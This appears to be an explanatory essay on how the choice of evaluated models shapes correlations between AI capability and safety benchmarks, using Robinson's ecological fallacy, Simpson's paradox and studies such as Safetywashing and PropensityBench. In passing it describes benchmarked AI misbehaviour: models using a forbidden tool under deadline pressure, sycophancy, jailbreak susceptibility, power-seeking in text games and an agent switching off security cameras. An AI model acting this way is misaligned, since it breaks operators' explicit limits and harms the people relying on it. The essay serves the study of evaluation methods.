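# How the choice and mix of evaluated models shapes conclusions about safety and capability

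## What a correlation across models can say about training

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Many organisations, called developers, train them, and researchers compare the models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks measure capability, such as skill at mathematics or programming, and others measure safety, such as how often a model refuses to help with a crime. A study usually runs its benchmarks on a panel, which is the set of models it evaluates. Most panels include models that differ in developer, size, release date and kind of fine-tuning, which is the further training that follows the first long pass over text.

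A researcher can relate a capability benchmark to a safety benchmark by plotting one point per model, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, and computing a correlation coefficient, usually Pearson's r. It ranges from −1 to +1. At +1 all the points lie on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie on a falling one, and near 0 there is no straight-line trend.

A clearly positive r across the panel does not by itself show that a developer will make its next model safer by making it more capable. The March 2026 blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including compliance with the written specification of how they should behave, though it adds that the improvement falls short of what the higher stakes require. It is easy to move from such a correlation to a causal claim without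 noticing. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer through long tasks, reports a positive correlation between capability and safety but words its conclusion causally, saying that capability "provides only partial safety benefits".

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, also draws this kind of inference, but from a weak correlation. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability, and concludes that making models "smarter" does not inherently make them safer. That may well be true, but a weak correlation across a mixed set of models is poor evidence for it, for the same reasons that a strong correlation would be poor evidence of the opposite.

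A chart of safety against capability across models is more useful for some questions than others. A company choosing among all the models on the market wants to know whether more capable models tend to be safer, and it can read this directly from the chart if the evaluated models resemble those on the market. A customer tied to one developer wants to know whether that developer's larger model is safer than its smaller one, so other developers' models are of little use. An engineer at the developer wants to know what will happen to safety if the next training run differs from the last in a single choice, such as filtering the data, changing the amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) or adding training in refusal. The chart may not include any two models that differ only in that choice.

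A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a name, an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in size or version. The pooled correlation uses every model in the panel, regardless of family. The between-family correlation uses only the family averages. The within-family correlation uses only the differences between models in the same family. An analyst can calculate it for one family, or for several together after subtracting each family's mean from its models' scores.

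### Robinson's illiteracy figures

Sociologists faced this problem long before researchers began evaluating language models. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), W. S. Robinson criticized researchers for using correlations across areas to draw conclusions about people. They often had figures only for areas, such as the percentage of immigrants and the crime rate in each district. Robinson complained that they tacitly substituted correlations between these figures for correlations between the properties of individuals, because the latter were not available.

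For the 1930 census of the United States Robinson could compute both. Among people aged ten and over, about 1.3 million of 13.2 million foreign-born residents were illiterate, or 10%, against 2.6 million of 84.1 million native-born residents, or 3%. Taking persons as the unit, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was therefore positive, at +0.118. Taking the 48 states as the unit, and correlating the percentage of foreign-born with the percentage of illiterates, he got −0.526. With the country cut into the Census Bureau's nine large divisions the figure was −0.619. (Researchers later found an error in his state-level data; the corrected figure for states is −0.46, which leaves the argument as it was.)

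The state-level and individual-level correlations have opposite signs because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. That pattern doesn't depend on any individual immigrant's schooling. Robinson used tables to make the general point that a state's percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents don't determine how many residents are both. The same two percentages can fit many populations with quite different correlations among their members.

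Robinson concluded that a correlation between groups cannot stand in for a correlation between individuals. Sociologists later used the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a relation within groups, or for individuals, from a relation between groups.

The error can be serious even when the sign stays the same. In Robinson's other example, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was +0.203 for persons, +0.773 for states and +0.946 for the nine divisions. The last is almost five times the first. The size of the coefficient also depended on the group boundaries. A study of AI models can likewise group them by family, by developer or by country, and there is no reason to expect the between-group correlation to be the same for each grouping.

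Researchers who study a panel of models have an advantage over Robinson's predecessors because they have a score for each model, not just an average for each developer. But many panels include only one model from each developer. The correlation in such a panel is entirely between developers, just as a correlation in a census of one resident per state would be entirely between states.

### Simpson's paradox, and when to divide the data

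The obvious remedy is to look inside the groups, but whether it is the right one depends on more than the numbers. The standard illustration is Simpson's paradox, in which an association disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example with figures from E. H. Simpson's 1951 paper. In a population of 52 patients, 20 of the 40 who received a treatment recovered, as did 6 of the 12 who did not. Half of each group recovered, so the treatment looks useless. Yet treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients among both men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7, or 62% against 57%) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5, or 44% against 40%).

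The reversal occurs because each overall recovery rate is a weighted average of the rates for men and women, and the weights differ between treated and untreated patients. Men recovered more often than women whether treated or not, but most of the treated patients were women and most of the untreated ones were men. If the share of men had been the same in both groups, the reversal could not have occurred.

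Gender is a confounder in this example. A confounder is a cause of both variables, and it can make them correlate when neither affects the other or, as here, hide a real effect. The remedy is to compare like with like, in this case men with men and women with women, and then average the results, which shows that the treatment helps.

The same figures can require a different analysis if the causes behind them differ. The encyclopedia contrasts the trial with a case in which birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A researcher who wants to know the pill's total effect should not compare pregnant women only with pregnant women, because preventing pregnancy is part of what the pill does. Pregnancy is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. The table of numbers can be identical whether the third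 variable is a confounder or a mediator, so no statistical test on the table can settle whether to divide it by that variable. That decision requires knowledge of what causes what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this into a usable rule, the back-door criterion. Under this rule, a researcher estimating the effect of X on Y holds fixed a set of variables that blocks every path between them that begins with a cause of X (typically a common cause of both), and does not hold fixed anything that X itself causes.

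In a panel of models, the developer is an easy common cause to identify, because its money, staff and attitude to safety exist before any particular model and can raise both the model's capability and its safety. *LPS-Bench* finds the clearest trend among proprietary models and lists safety tuning among the likely reasons for their higher scores. If richer developers do more safety tuning and more of everything else, capability and safety will rise together across the market even if neither affects the other. Researchers studying the effect of capability on safety should then compare models from the same developer.

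Instruction following is harder to control for. *LPS-Bench* also mentions it as a likely reason that stronger models are safer. If greater capability makes a model follow instructions better, and following instructions makes it safer, then comparing only models that follow instructions equally well removes that effect of capability on safety.

Comparing groups over time can also mislead when their membership changes. Average scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admission test, rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, while the average fell among students at every grade level from A+ down to C. Schools had become more generous with grades, so each grade lost its best students to the one above, and dividing the data by grade gave a misleading trend. The same can happen when a researcher sorts models into "small" and "flagship", since a model that counted as a flagship two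 years ago may count as small today.

### Nine models from three developers

A hypothetical panel of models shows how much the correlations can differ. Three developers, A, B and C, each have one family of three models. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Developer | Smallest model (capability / safety) | Middle model | Largest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 60 | 50 / 55 | 60 / 50 | 50 / 55 |
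| B | 60 / 75 | 70 / 70 | 80 / 65 | 70 / 70 |
| C | 80 / 90 | 90 / 85 | 100 / 80 | 90 / 85 |

Within each developer's family, safety falls in a straight line by 5 points for each 10-point gain in capability, so the within-developer correlation is −1. The three developers' averages lie on a rising straight line, so the between-developer correlation is +1. The pooled correlation over all nine models is +0.71. In a published paper, that would pass for strong evidence that capability and safety go together. Across this market they do, but if developer A uses the pooled trend as a forecast, it will expect 10 more points of capability to bring 5 more points of safety, even though safety fell by 5 points for each such gain among its own models.

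Both scores average 70 across the nine models in the panel. The squared deviations from 70 add up to 3,000 for capability and 1,500 for safety. Multiplying each model's capability deviation by its safety deviation and adding the products also gives 1,500. The pooled correlation is this last sum divided by the square root of the product of the other two: 1,500 / √(3,000 × 1,500) = 0.71.

Each of these sums splits cleanly in two. A model's distance from the panel average equals its developer's distance from the panel average plus the model's own distance from its developer's average. Multiply out and add over all models, and the mixed terms cancel, because deviations from a developer's average sum to zero within that developer. What remains is a between part and a within part:

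- capability: 3,000 = 2,400 between + 600 within
- safety: 1,500 = 1,350 between + 150 within
- products: 1,500 = 1,800 between − 300 within

The share of a score's variation that lies between groups goes by the symbol η² (eta squared). For capability it is 2,400 / 3,000 = 0.8 and for safety 1,350 / 1,500 = 0.9. Dividing the third line by √(3,000 × 1,500), and writing each part of it as a correlation times the matching spreads, gives an identity that holds for any grouped data:

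r_total = η_x η_y r_between + √((1 − η_x²)(1 − η_y²)) r_within

Here x is capability and y is safety. The between-group correlation counts each group in proportion to its size, and the within-group correlation uses deviations from group means. Robinson published the same relation solved for the between-group term. With the numbers above, the between-developer correlation has weight √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85 and the within-developer correlation has weight √(0.2 × 0.1) = 0.14, so r_total = 0.85 × 1 + 0.14 × (−1) = 0.71.

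The weights matter more than the particular result. If the developers' averages and the two shares stay fixed, the pooled correlation is 0.71 when the within-developer correlation is −1, 0.85 when it is 0, and 0.99 when it is +1. The pooled correlation is therefore strongly positive whether every family in the panel follows a perfect falling line or a perfect rising one.

A weak pooled correlation is no more informative. *PropensityBench* reports a correlation of 0.10. Suppose, for illustration, that its models cluster by developer as much as these nine do. The 0.10 would then be consistent with a correlation of +1 within developers and −0.05 between them, or with −1 within developers and +0.28 between them. That capability has no effect on safety is only one of many possible explanations for the result.

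Robinson asked when the correlation across groups would equal the correlation across individuals. He found that this requires the within-group correlation to be at least as large as the overall individual correlation, which he thought practically never happened because people in the same area resemble one another. He was thinking of census districts, and model families might behave differently, but it would be odd to assume so without checking.

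### What changes when the panel changes

The same nine models support several other findings, depending on which of them a study includes. A team with a small budget might well evaluate only each developer's most capable model. That leaves three points, 60/50, 80/65 and 100/80, which have a correlation of +1. No statistical method can recover the falling lines from those points.

The pooled correlation depends on which models are included, even when the models themselves stay the same. Excluding developer C, perhaps because access to its models costs too much, leaves six models and lowers the correlation from +0.71 to +0.38. Excluding B instead raises it to +0.79. Keeping all three developers but including only the five models with a capability between 60 and 80 gives +0.51.

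A range effect is a change in a correlation caused by evaluating a wider or narrower spread of models. It occurs because a correlation measures how tightly the points follow a line relative to how far they spread. Without C, the share of variation between developers falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for capability and from 0.9 to 0.77 for safety, so the between-developer term has less weight in the correlation and the within-developer term has more. Two studies can therefore report quite different correlations for the same underlying relations because their panels covered different ranges. A reader who compares the two coefficients may wrongly conclude that the relation has weakened over time or that one team made an error.

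The perfect between-developer correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on only three averages. Nine models from three developers provide less information than nine unrelated models would, so the effective sample size is smaller than nine, and adding a tenth model from developer C would help little.

### Separate slopes within and between families

A correlation measures how closely data points follow a line. A forecast needs the line's slope, which is how many points of safety go with one more point of capability. Here too, there are two slopes, but a single regression gives only one.

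*To center or not to center?* (Hamaker and Grasman, 2015) uses typing to illustrate the difference between slopes within and across people. A person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual, but people who type fast on average make fewer, because they tend to be practised typists. The slope of typos against speed is therefore positive within a person and negative across people. To estimate the slope across people, the analyst regresses each person's average number of typos on their average speed. To estimate the slope within people, the analyst first subtracts each person's averages from their scores and then fits a line to the resulting deviations.

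Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, recommend estimating both in one equation, at least as a starting point for any analysis of grouped data. For model i of developer j, and leaving out any further variables, it reads

y_ij = β_0 + β_W (x_ij − x̄_j) + β_B x̄_j + u_j + e_ij

where x̄_j is the average capability of developer j's models, β_W is the within-developer slope, β_B is the between-developer slope, u_j is whatever sets developer j apart that its average capability does not account for, and e_ij is the remainder for the individual model. In the invented panel β_W is −0.5, β_B is +0.75, and both remainders are zero. An ordinary regression of safety on capability that ignores developers gives a slope of +0.5, which is 0.8 × 0.75 plus 0.2 × (−0.5). It describes neither the families nor the differences between them. Bell and colleagues make the same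 complaint about the commonly used multilevel model with a single slope, which risks being an "uninterpretable blend" of two processes. Where the two slopes are in fact equal, they add, one slope is the better choice, because it draws on all the variation at once. A standard test can check whether they are.

The gap between the two slopes measures how much safety differs between developers' equally capable models, per point of difference in the developers' average capability. In the example, the gap is 0.75 − (−0.5) = 1.25. Developers A and B each have a model with a capability of 60, but A's has a safety score of 50 and B's has 75. B's average capability is 20 points higher than A's, and 20 × 1.25 gives the 25-point difference in safety. Something other than capability must account for that difference, such as training data, spending on safety, or some other practice of the developer.

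The within-developer slope is attractive because anything constant across a developer's models, measured or not, cannot affect the differences among them. *Causal Inference With Observational Data and Unobserved Confounding Variables* gives a similar explanation using temperature at different field sites, where the site average acts as a proxy for confounders that belong to the site as a whole. *Fixed or Random Effects* adds the condition that the analyst must specify the relevant group means correctly. If a developer overhauled its safety training between one model family and the next, averaging over all its models combines two training regimes, and the difference between them can again confound the slope. More elaborate regressions also let each family have its own trend.

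In real data on language models, the correlation between group averages can differ from the correlation within groups as sharply as in the invented panel. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, studied whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer dropped, for four models and the same questions in eight languages. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the drops were much larger in languages where the models were less confident, with a correlation of −0.97 between the eight language averages. Among answers within a single language, the correlation was −0.01. The groups here are languages, not developers, and there are only eight averages. Still, someone with only the averages would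 have concluded that models rely on their reasoning more when they are less confident, a pattern that does not appear within a language.

### Why siblings do not isolate a training choice

The within-family slope comes closer than the pooled slope to answering the engineer's question, but it still doesn't answer it. Bell and colleagues warn in their first footnote that the word "effect", in phrases like "within effect", does not imply a cause.

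Models in the same family differ in several ways at once. A larger model may have more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), more training data, a different amount of reinforcement learning and a later release date, and its developer may have tested it more heavily before release because it was the flagship. Subtracting the family average removes what the siblings share, but not the confounders that vary between them.

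*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on human-rights scenarios and concludes that capability gains bring little or no safety within the Claude and Gemini families. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 adds 0.71 to the capability score and lowers the harm score, on which higher is safer, by 0.09. Going from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro adds 0.61 to capability and 0.11 to safety, while going to Gemini 3.5 Flash adds 0.58 and 0.05. The conclusion is a fair description of the available models and useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but it is weaker as a claim about how capability itself affects safety. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differ in both tier and version, so the 0.09 drop reflects every difference between them, including any changes Anthropic made to its safety training between those releases.

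The gap between sibling models can reverse from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash, with mean scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic, with 1.46 against 1.53. Both gaps and the change between generations were statistically significant. The tests used thousands of scored answers, so there is little reason to doubt that these particular models differ, but more answers from the same few models would not identify which of their many differences is responsible. Size alone can hardly explain the reversal, since Pro is the larger model in both generations. *The Granularity Gap* suggests that Google may have switched to a method such as direct preference optimisation,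 which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, but says it cannot confirm any change of method.

A comparison within a model family cannot show the effect of a training choice that every model in the family shares. If a developer gives every model in a family the same refusal training, for example, its effect appears only in the differences between families, where it is mixed with the effects of everything else that differs between developers.

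A developer can raise capability through different training choices, such as enlarging the model, cleaning the data or adding reinforcement learning, and there is no reason to expect these all to change safety by the same amount or in the same direction. The slope of safety against capability reflects whichever mix of these choices the developer happened to use. The engineer is asking about what causal inference calls an intervention, in which someone sets one variable from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. The closest practical equivalent is for one developer to train two versions of a model that differ in a single choice and run the same benchmarks on both.

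## Safety benchmarks and general capability across 26 chat models

Much of the debate over what safety benchmarks measure goes back to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), a study from the Center for AI Safety. It compared dozens of safety benchmarks with a single measure of general capability and found a strong correlation for around half of them. The paper defines safetywashing as presenting a gain in capability as an advance in safety. If a safety score rises whenever a developer trains a bigger model, the developer can advertise that model as safer without having done any work on safety.

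The results cover only models from 2023 and the first half of 2024, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. GPT-4o, one of the strongest closed models of the time, was clearly ahead of all of them in a supplementary comparison, and today's models are far ahead of GPT-4o.

### From twelve tests to one capability score

Ren and colleagues start the calculation with a table that has one row per model and one column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage). They standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with a wide spread of scores does not dominate.

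They then need one number per model, which they get from a weighted sum of the twelve columns. Principal component analysis picks the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. If B is the standardised table and v the list of weights, the capability scores are Bv. This first component accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the table for the 26 chat models, and for 78.3% in a separate run on 27 base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned for conversation. Whether the component is a general ability is a separate question. A plain average of the twelve tests would probably give much the same ranking, as a co-author said when a reader asked why they had not used one.

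The last step is to correlate the capability score with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. The study uses Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on the models' ranks instead of their scores. It measures whether more capable models tend to rank as safer and ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a single extreme model has less influence. The study reports correlations as percentages, so its 78.7% for MT-Bench means a correlation of 0.787.

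Ren and colleagues also correlate each safety benchmark with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. They have compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models, using published figures where they exist and otherwise estimating compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

### Strong, weak and negative correlations

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Chat models, with compute | Base models |
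|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages | 0.888 | 0.916 | 0.905 |
| ETHICS | everyday moral judgements | 0.822 | 0.816 | 0.703 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.831 | 0.697 |
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation, rated by a language model | 0.787 | 0.798 | 0.642 |
| Chatbot Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 0.621 | 0.615 | – |
| CrowS-Pairs | social stereotypes | 0.285 | 0.028 | −0.316 |
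| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.314 | −0.152 | −0.792 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | not guessing from stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.373 | −0.175 | 0.308 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.668 | −0.668 | −0.656 |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 | −0.911 | −0.925 |

The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT correlate at 0.815, and Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.40 low. By these standards, MT-Bench behaves like another capability benchmark. Chatbot Arena's correlation with the capability score is 0.62, about the same as that of MATH, a set of competition problems that is itself used to compute the score.

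WMDP is a knowledge test with its score inverted, so a strong negative correlation with capability is nearly guaranteed. The "around half" figure depends on which benchmarks are on the list. The study counts GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety benchmark because researchers use it in experiments on supervising models with more knowledge than their supervisors. GPQA correlates with capability at 0.78. In the version that Ren and colleagues published at NeurIPS, it is part of the capability score.

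The mix of positive and negative correlations with capability looks like a lasting feature of safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted statistical models to eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found three distinct abilities behind them. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance. One benchmark ran in the opposite direction to the rest of its cluster because it penalises models for refusing harmless requests. Whether more capable models are safer may therefore depend on the benchmark, even for the same panel of models.

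### The panel

Eight developers trained the 26 chat models. Alibaba trained eight of the models, the Qwen 1.5 family, which range from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. Meta trained five, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained three each, and the other four developers trained one or two each. Capability scores range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral's largest.

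This very wide spread in capability makes the correlations stronger. The fourteen models with capability scores above zero have a standard deviation of 1.4, against 3.0 for the whole panel. If MT-Bench scores follow a straight line in capability with equal scatter everywhere, and the 0.79 is a Pearson correlation, then the correlation among those fourteen models would be only about 0.52, even though the line is the same. For someone choosing between the better models of 2024, capability would therefore have been a much poorer guide to MT-Bench scores than it was across the whole panel.

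The published scores also show how much of the spread lies between developers. Ranking the 26 models by capability and splitting the variation in ranks puts about 40% of it between developers and 60% within them. In the invented panel of the previous section, 80% of the variation in capability lay between developers, and the pooled correlation revealed almost nothing about what happened inside a family. Here it reveals a good deal. Spearman's coefficient is a Pearson correlation of ranks, so the same identity applies, and the between-developer term can contribute at most √0.40 = 0.63. MT-Bench's 0.79 is more than that. Whatever the split of the MT-Bench scores themselves, the within-developer correlation of ranks must be at least

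√(0.787² − 0.395) / √(1 − 0.395) = 0.61

The unrounded share is 0.395. The same formula gives at least 0.66 for TruthfulQA and −0.78 or stronger for WMDP's biology questions. Chatbot Arena's 0.62 is just under the ceiling, so the argument rules out nothing in that case.

Even among models from the same developer, the more capable model usually got the higher MT-Bench score, so differences between developers cannot fully explain the strongest correlations.

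The NeurIPS version partly tests how much the results depend on which models are included. It covers 22 chat models, leaving out Mixtral 8x22B, Databricks's DBRX, Falcon 180B and the smallest Qwen. These are three of the six most capable models and the least capable one. It also uses a slightly different set of capability benchmarks. The strong correlations barely change: TruthfulQA is at 0.83 instead of 0.81, sycophancy is at −0.73 instead of −0.67, and WMDP's biology questions stay at about −0.87. But the correlation for BBQ's ambiguous questions is +0.29 instead of −0.37. Leaving out four models can't explain that difference alone, because even if they had the most extreme scores, removing them would only raise the correlation to about zero. The change in capability benchmarks, or some change in the scoring, must also have contributed.

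The two versions also report correlations of opposite sign for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that records how often a model seeks power or breaks ethical rules. The correlations are −0.46 to −0.53 in one version and +0.46 to +0.55 in the other. The sizes are so close that the most likely cause is a reversed scoring scale in one of them. Yet the NeurIPS text concludes from its figures that power-seeking decreases with model scale. Neither sign is reliable enough to cite until the direction of scoring is confirmed.

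### The objection about later models

The authors also presented their results in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, where a commenter raised the problem of confounding. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have done more safety research, and this alone could produce the correlation. In that case, the correlation reflects how AI development has gone so far and is weak evidence about the benchmark itself. The commenter added that WMDP's correlation would turn positive if developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, and that anyone could deliberately lower a correlation by choosing more models with safety interventions.

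Adding only a few models can greatly weaken a correlation. If safety falls with every increase in capability across ten models, Spearman's correlation is −1. Suppose the developer then removes the dangerous knowledge from copies of the three most capable models, which leaves the copies' capability unchanged and makes them safer than all ten originals. The correlation across all thirteen models is −0.15, even though the original ten are unchanged.

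A co-author conceded most of this in reply, agreeing that the correlations depend on the models and capability benchmarks and should not be read as causal. The co-author added that the paper does not claim the correlations will persist in stronger models or under new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical starting point for guessing which safety problems will remain as models grow. An earlier draft emphasized the "model class", the mix of training techniques behind a model, more than the final paper does, and the co-author thought the method made most sense within one class or even one family. Unfortunately, the final paper left out this analysis, which could have answered the objection.

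The study's base models provide evidence on whether safety training produced the correlations. Developers do most of their safety training after the base model is finished, so correlations produced by that training should largely vanish in base models. But in base models, capability still correlates with TruthfulQA at 0.70, ETHICS at 0.70 and MT-Bench at 0.64. Later safety work cannot explain these correlations, although differences in the original training data might.

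The commenter was right about refusals. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks is −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. On a test of whether models decline to help with cyberattacks, the correlation with capability is −0.20 among base models and +0.40 among chat models. Fine-tuning changed the relation between capability and safety, so a "capabilities correlation" depends on both the benchmark and how the models were trained. The negative correlation among base models may also arise partly because weak models can't write coherently enough to produce anything harmful.

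### A correlation that reverses with the choice of models

The clearest demonstration of how much the choice of models matters concerns image classifiers. Readers could easily miss it because half of it is in one version of the paper and half in another. Both halves relate a classifier's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to its accuracy under an attack that changes every pixel very slightly, in whichever direction most confuses the classifier. Adversarial training, or training on such altered images, makes classifiers more resistant, and a developer can choose how large the alterations are.

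In one version of the paper, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is −0.42 across 63 adversarially trained classifiers. In the NeurIPS version, the correlation is strongly positive.

The difference comes from which models each panel includes. Of the 63 classifiers, 51 use one of only four network designs, each trained against alterations at nine or fourteen strengths, from barely perceptible to severe. Stronger adversarial training typically lowers ordinary accuracy and increases resistance, so resistance tends to fall as accuracy rises in this panel. The NeurIPS panel includes only classifiers trained at the two highest strengths of one type of alteration. Because their training is nearly the same, these classifiers differ mainly in network quality, and better networks do better on both measures.

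Both correlations are correct. An engineer needs the downward one to decide how strongly to apply adversarial training to a given network, and the upward one to choose a network at a fixed strength. The panel of 63 is also unusual because it contains many models that differ in a single training choice, while the set of language models does not.

### What the correlations support

There is good evidence that scores on MT-Bench, TruthfulQA and several other benchmarks correlate with general capability across the models of 2024. The correlation holds for both chat and base models, and it remains when four models are removed. In the strongest cases, it must also hold among sibling models.

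Raising a model's capability plausibly raises its score, at least if the developer does it by training a larger model. The eight Qwen models differ mainly in size, and most of the other models also have siblings of different sizes. The correlations with compute support this too, since developers choose compute in advance, while capability is an outcome. But these correlations add less evidence than they seem to, because compute and the capability score are nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.965 among base models. Siblings also differ in more than size, and the panel can't show what happens when a developer gains capability in some other way.

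The correlations compare finished models and don't measure what a safety method does to any one model, so they can't show that a particular method adds nothing. Ren and colleagues come close to making that claim about scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise models that surpass their supervisors. They write that because GPQA and QuALITY scores correlate with capability, many methods in the field tend to be repackaged ways of enhancing capability.

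Their own treatment of the Brier score shows why. The Brier score measures the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and what turns out to be true, so lower is better, and it splits into two parts:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

For a model that always states the same confidence in its answers, the Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the calibration error, which is zero when the model is right exactly as often as it claims. The second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and says so scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and says so scores 0.24, though both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better) correlates with accuracy at 0.955, and Ren and colleagues rightly warn against using it to compare the calibration of different models.

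A model that is right 60% of the time but claims 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.33. A method that corrects its confidence lowers the score to 0.24 without making the model any more capable. The method works as intended, even though the benchmark has a correlation of 0.955 with general capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score can isolate calibration when the model is held fixed. They worry that researchers ignore such norms once a benchmark becomes popular, which is a fair but separate point about incentives.

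A correlation also doesn't measure how many points a score changes as capability increases. Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that this amount is what matters for safetywashing. A benchmark can rank models almost exactly by capability even when all their scores are within a few points of each other, which leaves little improvement for anyone to advertise. The co-author largely agreed, and said the paper had mainly used correlations to have one standard measure across benchmarks.

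### PropensityBench and the correlation of 0.10

*PropensityBench*, from November 2025, reports a weak correlation, which looks like the opposite result. But it measures capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which *Safetywashing* had classed as a safety benchmark, under alignment with human preferences.

The test gives a model a task and two tools that could each complete it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and explain the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, while up to twelve messages put the model under growing pressure to finish, such as from a deadline or a lack of money. The propensity score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point. Since either tool could complete the task, skill should matter little, so a weak correlation with capability is partly by design.

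| Developer | Propensity score under full pressure (lower is safer) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 10.5, o4-mini 15.8, o3-mini 33.2, GPT-4o 46.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 12.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 32B 22.9, Qwen 3 8B 75.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 55.4, Llama 3.1 8B 66.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 77.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.0 |

Even as a description of the market, 0.10 is weak evidence that capability and safety are unrelated. With twelve independent models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.64. The upper end is as high as the correlation between Chatbot Arena and capability that Ren and colleagues count as evidence of a close link. The sign is also uncertain, because the text defines safety as 100 minus the propensity score, but the chart's caption gives the same positive 0.10 for the propensity score itself. If the caption is right, more capable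 models would be very slightly less safe.

The developer matters much more than the rating. About 71% of the variance in these scores is between developers, compared with about 36% if the twelve models were randomly assigned to five groups of the same sizes. Within developers, the direction of the relationship varies. OpenAI's o3 is safer than the smaller o4-mini, and the larger Llama is safer than the smaller one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is less safe than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such a mixture can easily produce a pooled correlation near zero.

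Comparisons between models in the same family also depend on the test conditions. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios and its successor, 2.5 Flash, did so in 36.5%, but under full pressure 2.5 Flash was the safer of the two. When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8 to 59.3, worse than the older o3-mini's 50.8.

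The conclusion that capability does not guarantee safety is still correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings in the panel but used the forbidden tool in 79% of scenarios, and one such counterexample is enough, regardless of the correlation. The paper's stronger claim, that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety, would need more models and a comparison that separates the effect of capability from differences between developers.

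*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several other tests of agents, models that act through tools, more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. It calls this evidence preliminary. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of such benchmarks, found that some of its correlations disappeared as its panel of models grew.

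## Agent-safety correlations as the panel grew from 7 models to 40

Most studies publish only the correlations from their final panel, so readers can't tell how much the results depended on when the researchers stopped adding models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit, Youting Wang and four colleagues added models in stages and reported how their conclusions changed. Several correlations that looked strong in the early panels became weak or vanished.

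The team wanted to know whether a company choosing a model to run an agent can rely on any single safety benchmark. The first full panel has up to 22 models from nine developers: six from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind today's best. Not every model could complete every test, so the number of models varies by correlation.

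### Judging, resisting and refusing

The three benchmarks that most of the models completed measure quite different things. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can judge, from a record of another agent's actions, whether that agent acted safely. In one record, a user who is leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and it turns off the security cameras too; the evaluated model only has to notice the problem.

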